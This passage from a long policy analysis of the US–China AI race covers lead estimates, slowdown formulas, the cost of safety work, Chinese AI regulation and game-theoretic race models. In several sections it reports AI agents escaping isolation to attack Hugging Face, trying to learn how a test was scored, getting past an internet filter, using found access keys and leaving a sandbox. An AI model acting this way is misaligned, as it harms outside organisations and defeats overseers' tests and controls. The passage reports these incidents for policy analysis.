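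|---|---|
| Today's speed | 7 months' worth |
| Twice as fast | 14 months' worth |
| Five times as fast | Almost 3 years' worth |
| 25 times as fast | More than 14 years' worth |

The last row uses the AI Futures Project's extreme case of a research workforce 1,000 times as large. In that case, China would still reach each capability seven months after America if it went through the same acceleration, but for most of that time it would face American systems far more advanced than its own. This is why people who expect rapid self-improvement care much more about a short lead.

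The lag in months could also grow. Automated AI researchers need chips to run on, and with fewer chips, China would run fewer of them. American companies might also keep their best systems for internal research, leaving Chinese developers with nothing new to distil. But if China stole a model that was good at AI research, it could start accelerating its own research at once.

As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that a company working at full speed needs 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. With a seven-month lag, China would be 11 months into the same process when America finished. The group is very unsure of the speed, and if the process were faster, a seven-month lag would be a larger share of it.

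Chips limit how far self-improvement can go, because researchers need them to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task that AI can complete. In this model, growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does task length. But the model assumes that better software can't set off runaway progress without more chips, so it forecasts what would happen if chips are a firm limit and can't be used as evidence that they are.

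A huge technical lead might also not last long enough to be useful. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese developers would probably be well placed to follow even if an American company built superintelligence first. The author doubts America would keep a monopoly unless its advantage were immediately decisive. Cyberattacks might be the quickest way to use such an advantage, because they need little new equipment.

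### How long would it take China to catch up?

The effect of an American slowdown depends on three numbers. Let L be America's lead in months of progress, s America's speed after slowing down, and v China's speed. Both speeds are fractions of America's present speed. China gains v − s months of progress on America every month, so it catches up after

T = L / (v − s)

months. With a lead of seven months, the formula gives:

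| China's speed (v) | America stops (s = 0) | America at half speed (s = 0.5) | America at three-quarters speed (s = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 28 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 14 months | Never | Never |

The top row applies if China carries on at the same speed, as some people say it would. Even then, America could work at half speed for more than a year before losing the lead. The lower rows apply if China also slows down because it has fewer new American models and methods to learn from.

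mtslive's *America First* notices a tension in the usual argument for racing. Some of the people who say Chinese companies progress by copying American models also say China would overtake America if those models stopped improving. A follower that depends on the leader may be able to keep up without being able to take over. The author admits that this is speculation and would like someone to measure how much of each new foreign model comes from American ones.

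We can compare the formula with one published estimate. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if America stopped completely. This implies that China would progress at between a third and two-thirds of America's present speed. With a seven-month lead, that fraction is seven-twelfths, or 0.58.

If v stayed at 0.58 while America worked at half speed, China would take seven years to catch up. That is too optimistic for America, because China would still benefit from following a slower leader. If China's speed instead rises steadily from 0.58 when America stops to 1 when America works at full speed, v would be 0.79 at half speed and China would catch up in two years. This estimate is no more reliable than the group's guess of one year, but it is more realistic than assuming that American progress has no effect on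 China's.

China's pace of AI progress would also change during the slowdown. It would probably fall as China got closer to the American frontier, since there would be less left to copy. It could rise if Beijing put far more money into AI, or if Chinese AI became good enough to speed up its own development.

### Would a slowdown change the dates?

Astra has already reached the Critical level, so China's date for reaching it depends only on China's own speed. China has seven months of progress to make up. Counting from 1 September 2026, that would take until April 2027 at full speed, June 2027 at three-quarters speed and November 2027 at half speed. A real slowdown would start later than September, so it would delay China by less than these dates suggest.

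An American slowdown matters more for a capability level that nobody has reached. If America would reach such a level in 12 months at its present speed, China, which is seven months behind, would reach it in 19.

| | America reaches the level after | China reaches the level after |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 months | 19 months |
| America at half speed, China at full speed | 24 months | 19 months |
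| America at half speed, China at three-quarters speed | 24 months | 25 months |
| America and China both at half speed | 24 months | 38 months |

If America slowed down and China kept going at full speed, China would reach the next threshold five months before America, on the same date as without the slowdown. If China dropped to three-quarters speed, America would still be first by a month, and China would reach the threshold six months later than otherwise. An American slowdown can therefore delay a dangerous Chinese system even if China never agrees to slow down.

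### Restricting research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two kinds of American slowdown, which would affect China quite differently. In one, the US government restricts what companies can use to build models, such as research compute or AI that automates research. In the other, companies can keep building at full speed but must wait longer before releasing each new model.

ChinaTalk expects America to lose a chunk of its lead if it restricts research, but probably not all of it, because a company that loses half its compute loses less than half its progress. By the earlier formula, a company that halved its research compute and then let it grow at the usual rate would face a one-time delay of three to five months. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because running fewer experiments also means finding fewer new algorithms.

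A stricter limit could use up the whole lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that once companies reach Automated Coder, they should use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves 5% for improving models' capabilities, although the group assumes that the safety research would improve them as much as another 5% would. If a company had been using half its compute to improve capabilities, a drop to an effective 10% would set it back by 7 to 12 months.

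The group's other idea is to let companies use AI for research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow America little while AI adds little to research, but much more once self-improvement is under way, when a lead might matter most but the risk of losing control is also greatest.

Delaying releases would work differently because American companies would keep making progress in private. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month delay. If following American advances saves China about six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may not change much.

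By ChinaTalk's reckoning, the best American models are now about seven months ahead in public and nine in private. Suppose American companies held their models back for another six months:

| | Lead in public releases | Lead counting private models |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7 months | 9 months |
| After the delay, if China loses nothing | 1 month | 9 months |
| After the delay, if China loses six months of progress | 7 months | 15 months |

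The two lower rows are the extremes, and the truth probably lies between them. According to ChinaTalk, the delay would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. But anyone looking only at public rankings could conclude that China had nearly caught up, even though America's best private models were as far ahead as before.

The benefit of delaying a release would be smaller if China stole the weights or methods first. Release delays also don't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, where a loss of control could begin, so ChinaTalk doesn't count them as pacing. A government could combine release delays with restrictions on research.

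### Can America afford to slow down?

Parrack argues that America can slow down without harming its security, because its advantage in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in models. He assumes that slowing down is good for safety and examines only the effect on security. He has in mind measures such as limiting research compute while people keep using AI as widely as before.

His most practical argument is that racing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might lose little time overall if it prevented such setbacks. But this evidence comes mainly from one company, and nobody knows how many of those problems a slower pace would have prevented.

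Parrack makes a more general argument about research speed. With 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a leading American company could match the Chinese company's research compute with about 29% of its own. It could also spend 57% of its compute on research, twice as much as the Chinese company uses, and do research about 1.4 times as fast. The rest would be free for safety, security and customers.

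This makes a moderate slowdown look acceptable, but if an American and a Chinese company did the same amount of research and the Chinese one also copied the American one's results, China would progress faster. So Parrack's plan works only if American companies also get better at preventing distillation and theft. His plan includes this, and he argues that a slowdown would give them time to improve their security.

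Parrack's description of America's compute lead as "multiyear" also depends on Chinese compute growing slowly. If America has nine times as much compute as China, China would need just over three years to reach America's present level if its compute doubled every year, but 16 months if it grew fivefold a year.

### What if China pools its chips?

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might combine its compute while America's stays divided among competing companies. In the AI Futures Project's version of this scenario, the leading American project has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese one.

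That would leave very little room for a slowdown. If research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, the American project at full effort would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one. If it halved its research compute, it would be at best as fast as the Chinese project and at worst 13% slower. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one, the American company could halve its research compute and still be about 1.3 times as fast.

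But pooling chips in a national project would take them from Chinese companies that already have too few for their own customers and research. America could also respond by combining some of its own compute or ending the slowdown. A Chinese national project is worth watching for, but there is little public sign of one at the moment.

### What if export controls fail?

Export controls have failed repeatedly. According to Heim, mistakes in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, which helped DeepSeek's rise. Chinese companies also stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory because news of the December 2024 restrictions had leaked in July.

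American policy can change quickly as well. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's presumption against selling the H200 chip to China in December 2025. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. That is over 40% of the number of AI chips CSIS estimated China would have at the end of 2025, and the H200 is more powerful than most of those. Beijing has blocked most of the purchases, but it could let in the many H200s that are reportedly in Hong Kong.

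Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, with no chip exports or smuggling, America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage. If America's total compute fell from nine times China's to three times, China would be five to eight months behind instead of ten to 16. An American slowdown that seemed safe when it began might then use up that shorter lead.

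Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, objects that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. Huawei has improved its chips and gained customers because Chinese companies can't rely on American supply. Castro heads a think tank whose supporters include corporations, but some of the evidence supports him. Beijing also refused the H200, which suggests that it takes self-sufficiency seriously.

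If America slows down for only a year or two, it needs China's progress to be delayed, and China's new industry still has serious problems. The Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is usable. Castro objects that delaying China is not the same as strategic success, but that objection is much stronger against a slowdown that lasts into the 2030s.

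### What if America loses its lead by accident?

America might not notice that its lead was disappearing, because the size of the lead is uncertain and public tests don't cover secret models. If America slowed to half speed while China continued at full speed, a four-month lead would last eight months and an eight-month lead would last 16. Both leads are within the range of current estimates.

The AI Futures Project replies that America could speed up again if China came close. That is reasonable, since the chips would still be there, but speeding up would take time. Suppose it took three months to recognise the problem and another three to train a better model. In the 14-month case, America would have to change course by the eighth month, while it still led by three months. If China progressed at three-quarters speed, America could wait until the 22nd month. A theft could remove the lead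 at once, making either deadline useless.

A government could prepare by deciding in advance how small a lead it would accept and which tests it would use to measure that lead. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be before it could slow down, and reports that none of them had a clear answer.

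## Would skipping safety work make a project faster, and does China skip it?

Skipping routine safety work would probably save a project only days or weeks. Long pauses cause longer delays, but so do accidents, which set OpenAI back by weeks in 2026. China's leading developers publish much less safety work than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and outside testers have found weak safeguards in their models. But these developers still do some safety work, and Chinese regulators have been planning for loss of control since 2024.

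Formal models of AI races usually assume that a careless project moves faster. Testing uses chips and engineers that could have gone into building the next model, but some kinds of safety work take very little time.

### What safety work costs

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is cheap compared with training it. Astral Codex Ten guesses that two non-profits that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. It allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI, which pays higher salaries. That is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People who work at AI companies told its author that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and for checking where chips are.

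These are rough guesses that depend on his expectation that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. For a $1 billion training run, the same $25 million would be 2.5% of the cost.

Monitoring, which means watching how people and agents use a model and blocking dangerous requests, hurts a developer's business more than it slows its research. Anthropic, for instance, expects to lose some revenue because of its defences against distillation. Strict safeguards can also drive away legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A developer without such safeguards might win customers and spend the extra revenue on chips, but its research wouldn't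 speed up straight away.

Security work can help the leader in a race. Protecting weights and methods costs money and makes researchers' work harder, but it also stops a rival from catching up by theft. Astral Codex Ten notes that California's SB 53, which was passed for safety reasons, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights, and that the same security keeps out Chinese spies. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have much less to protect and already save money on security.

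Pausing is different because it delays a project by a week for every week it lasts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a red line. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

For everything except pauses, the earlier formula for turning compute into time gives a rough idea of what a project would gain. If safety work takes up a share s of a project's compute, dropping it multiplies the compute left for capabilities by 1/(1 − s). With effective compute growing by a factor of g each year, the project moves forward once by

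ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

years. The table converts this into days:

| Share of compute spent on safety | Gain with 15-fold yearly growth | Gain with fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 2 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 24 days |
| 25% | 39 days | 65 days |

Even a project that had been spending a quarter of its compute on safety would gain at most about two months by skipping that work, well short of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average.

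The formula leaves out researchers' time, which may be scarcer than chips, and the days that testing adds before a launch. But a developer can usually work on its next model while it tests the last one, so testing delays the release to customers more than it delays research.

### Alignment work that also improves the product

It is harder to estimate how much time a project would save by skipping alignment research, because customers want much of what that research produces. A model that does what people intend is both safer and easier to sell.

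The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For a model of GPT-3's size, the extra training used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The model became worse at some standard language tests, an effect the researchers called an alignment tax, but they removed most of this loss by mixing in some of the original training.

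A developer that skipped this work would have saved very little compute and ended up with a much less useful product. Similarly, a company that uses an agent to fix its software doesn't want it to use passwords it finds elsewhere. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 did this much less often than Mythos 5, even though it was more capable. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have moved faster without that safety work, but the work didn't stop it from improving its models.

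Other safety research has no obvious use in this year's product, such as studying whether a model would deceive its developers or working out what its internal calculations mean. An unsafe project could drop this research and keep the kind that customers pay for. The AI Futures Project's proposal for pacing implies that safety research is about a fifth as useful for capabilities as ordinary research. If so, a project that abandoned safety research would gain somewhat less than the table suggests.

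### What OpenAI's accidents cost

Unsafe systems can also slow their developer down. OpenAI's troubles began with a test of hacking skills in July 2026. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This spoiled the test as well as harming an outsider, because a developer learns little about an agent's skill at a task if the agent tries to work out the scoring instead.

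The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it took the company until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible. It then stopped several kinds of work:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Announced on 18 August | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | At least ten days |
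| Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | By 25 September | No end date given at the time |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Shelved |

The August dates come from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused training in September because an agent got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

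There were many smaller incidents to investigate as well. Parrack lists cases in which agents used a German software wiki as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and an Australian parks app.

OpenAI lost about three to ten times as much time to the two-week pause in August alone as it could have saved by dropping safety work that used 1% to 2% of its compute. But this evidence covers only one company over a few months, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Some of OpenAI's teams presumably kept working during the pauses, and more safety work beforehand might not have prevented the accidents.

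A more basic problem with using OpenAI as evidence is that it lost those weeks because it chose to stop. A project that didn't care about safety might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face, fixed nothing and kept training. Accidents slow such a project only if they damage its own work or if somebody else makes it stop.

Some accidents damage a developer's own work. An agent that regularly exceeds its permissions is hard to sell, so even a careless developer would have had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A training run that teaches a model to cheat on its tests wastes compute, even if nobody is worried about safety. Outsiders may also intervene. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments overreact to catastrophes, and that even a small AI disaster could affect the industry as the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. But if a system harms only strangers and nobody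 traces the harm to the developer, the developer may lose no time.

### What Chinese developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices twice a year. Seven outside experts assigned the grades for July 2026, including one from Beijing. This table shows their overall verdict and four of the six categories:

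| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | F | F |
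| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, the category most relevant to this question. It covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the results, and all three failed it. None has published a safety framework comparable to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, while at least 12 companies worldwide had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Z.ai and Alibaba do better on current harms, a category that includes privacy, watermarking and standard safety benchmarks, and both score higher than Meta there.

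The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. The reviewers said that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". But they credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products and some measures against threats from models it runs internally. They also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

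These grades partly measure openness. The experts relied largely on public documents and on a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. A company that tests its models carefully and publishes nothing would get a poor grade. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Kimi K3 came out, and it didn't grade Moonshot.

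Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, as Xu (2026) reported for China Daily in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. Such commitments are hard to check when a company doesn't publish a framework or test results.

### What the Chinese state asks for

Chinese regulators have written about the risk of losing control of AI since at least 2024. That September, a safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

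*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, goes further. It describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether progress will outpace people's ability to predict and control it. Its list of risks includes models that deceive their testers, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

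The same document makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and calls only for further study of common rules on catastrophic risks. It sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), so it doesn't prove that any developer has changed its behaviour.

The rules for agents are more specific. In May 2026, the internet regulator and two other government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the same Reuters article published in The Standard, reports that China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says the standard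 would be the world's first.

Much of this work deals with ordinary accidents. A Chinese report on agent safety proposed eight new standards but concentrated on problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chinese agencies can react quickly to such dangers. When the agent software OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about its vulnerabilities. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

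Loss of control seems to be a lower priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers loss of control unlikely in the near term.

### Censorship is a different kind of safety

Chinese officials also use the word "safety" to cover political control. TC260's framework covers illegal content, runaway agents and foreign export controls, which it classes as a threat to the supply chain. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to China's approach, and that parts of it are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI.

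Teaching a model to avoid forbidden political topics doesn't stop it from helping with a cyberattack. Counting every Chinese AI rule as safety work would therefore exaggerate how careful Chinese developers are about catastrophic risks. But censorship also takes effort, as DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude for it suggests, so a Chinese project that neglects the checks Americans worry about would still have others to carry out.

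China also lacks a strong institution for testing frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes, faces substantial challenges at home, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A state research institute called CAICT runs safety evaluations, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a process in which companies are invited to register. In both China and the United States, the people who know how to test models often have no power over releases, while the officials with that power can't test models themselves, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

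### Do the safeguards work?

The safeguards of Chinese models have often failed in tests published by outsiders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not hold it back in hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and those of DeepSeek V4 Pro were easy to get around. Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped from a sandbox provided by UK AISI. The firm's founder said the model has no guardrails against this kind of use, which makes it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. His company does cybersecurity research, so it may benefit from such warnings, but the government testing is consistent with his claim.

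Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority also tested coding models and found that most had insufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, has tracked leading models over a longer period. In its earlier results, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. Scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell, which suggests that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards when they try. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold,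 according to its *AI Safety in China*. Both reports cover the whole field, so they don't show that Chinese models caused the rise.

### Rushed and careful releases

Chinese companies release powerful models quickly. Scientific American reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and planned to publish its full weights by 27 July. That left outsiders less than two weeks to test the model before anyone could download it. A month earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios.

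The US government caused most of the American delay. The Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security. A country's users can therefore get a model later even when the developer has finished its own checks, though Anthropic could still use that time for research.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Chinese officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable danger. They also had reason to welcome the releases, because open models spread Chinese technology around the world and may improve China's image.

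Chinese developers have shown signs of more caution since then. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance created a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's briefings from September and October. These steps came soon after outsiders criticised Kimi K3, and they show that Chinese developers won't necessarily remain as careless as they were in July. But restrictions on a company's own service can't bind people who have already downloaded the weights.

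### How it looks from Beijing

The publicly documented break-ins of 2026 were by escaped American models, which hacked into outside organisations. The Chinese model Kimi K3 also left its sandbox, but it did not try to attack anyone else. American companies may disclose more than Chinese ones, so this doesn't prove that their models are more dangerous, but it does make it hard to assume that a model is safe because it is American.

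Chinese officials have publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI. TC260 warns in its framework about models that break out of tests and invade real systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about the same behaviour. Two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times reported.

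An official in Beijing could therefore use the American argument against the United States, saying that if China slowed down to work on safety, a rival with more chips, stronger models and a record of escaped agents would keep going.

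## What changes if there is more than one rival?

With several rivals, a leader finds it harder to win a race safely, and one country's restraint is less likely to prevent the harm. In most formal models of AI races, extra competitors raise the risk of disaster, though how much depends heavily on the assumptions. Training the best models is so expensive that only about a dozen companies are near the frontier, but people who download finished models don't have to pay for that training.

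### What the one-rival picture assumes

Much of the debate is about a race between two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this idea has taken hold in America, where in 2024 a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence.

On this view there is one follower, and it acts as a unit. Its lag tells the leader how much time it has for safety work, and one agreement with the follower's government would end the race. The actual field is more crowded:

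| Other actors | What they change |
|---|---|
| Several Chinese companies | A setback or a cautious decision at one company delays China less |
| Several American companies | The leader's closest rival is usually another American company |
| Other states | An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind them |
| Users of open-weight models | They can do harm without training a model or leading anyone |

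The seven-month average lag compares the best American model with the best Chinese one, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have each produced a leading Chinese model in 2026. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance of a serious setback, the chance of all three having one would be about 3%. Limits on chips affect every Chinese company at once, so they could set back all three together.

### The runner-up limits the leader's safety

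*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking less care. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

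A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the strongest team leads the next one by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

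(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can afford safety of min(1, Δ/e). If it took more care than that, the runner-up would overtake it.

If e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster with n teams is n/(n + 1), or 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The teams' capabilities divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the leader is on average 1/(n + 1) ahead of the next team, and its safety equals its lead. The paper's general formula, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same result when the highest possible capability, μ, is 1.

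The risk also depends on what the teams know. The paper's formulas give these figures for μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Danger rises with the number of teams in every row of the table. But the paper finds that adding teams can reduce danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

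These percentages are results of the model, not forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity between AI developers, and real capabilities aren't random draws from a range. The model also assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no safety precautions.

Lowering enmity helps in every row. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) suggests doing this by having developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half its prize to causes that every team valued as highly as winning, e would fall from 1 to 0.5. With full information, the risk would drop from 67% to 42% for two teams and from 83% to 67% for five. But the pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed it, which is harder to achieve with more competitors. It would also do little about a state that wants military power more than money.

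### Which lead counts?

The model measures capability and safety in the same units, so one unit of capability is the head start that a team would gain by dropping all its safety work. By the earlier calculation, even a project that spends a quarter of its compute on safety would gain only about two months this way. A seven-month lead over China is about 3.5 times as long, so an American leader with no other rivals could do all its safety work and still stay ahead.

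But Δ is the lead over the next team, whatever country it is in. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made their large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. Suppose that the leader's closest American competitor is one month behind. With e set to 1, the leader can afford these levels of safety:

| Delay that full safety would cause | China is the only rival, seven months behind | An American rival is one month behind |
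|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 (full safety) | 0.5 |
| 7 months | 1 (full safety) | 0.14 |
| 14 months | 0.5 | 0.07 |

American companies may mind losing to each other less than losing to China. If e were 0.5 between them, the numbers in the last column would double, but only the top one would reach full safety.

A national lead over China therefore gives American companies time for safety work only if they stop racing each other during that time. They would have to agree to this, or their government would have to require it. Lengthening the lead over China, for instance through tighter chip controls, gives no extra time to a company whose closest competitor is American.

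### When everyone would prefer to be careful

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe work is s times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but a company that always works unsafely has a probability p of losing everything it has gained. In a short race for a very large prize, two boundaries matter:

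- All the companies do better if they all work safely when p > 1 − 1/s.
- Safe behaviour spreads by itself when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are at 33% and 78% risk. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk for everyone. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that companies work safely. In between, companies work unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely.

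The upper boundary is so high because a safe company gets nothing from the final prize if its rival works unsafely, and only a share if its rival also works safely. An unsafe company either shares the prize or takes all of it. Han and colleagues found that adding teams mainly changes this upper boundary. We can estimate the change using the same payoffs. If a company has four rivals and thinks every number of unsafe rivals from zero to four is equally likely, it will choose safety only when p is above 94%. The range in which companies race against their common interest therefore grows from 33–78% with two companies to 33–94% with five.

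The conclusion can reverse in a long race, where companies' earnings along the way matter more than the final prize. Han and colleagues found that if the risk is low, companies in such a race may be more careful than is best for society.

Their model also assumes that every company is equally likely to compete with and imitate every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) replaced this assumption with networks in which a few companies have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became less common in almost every case they simulated. A grid where each company had four neighbours made hardly any difference. The AI industry is probably closer to the uneven network, since many developers follow the leading few. If so, persuading a few influential companies to act safely could do a disproportionate amount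 of good.

### Can two rivals restrain each other?

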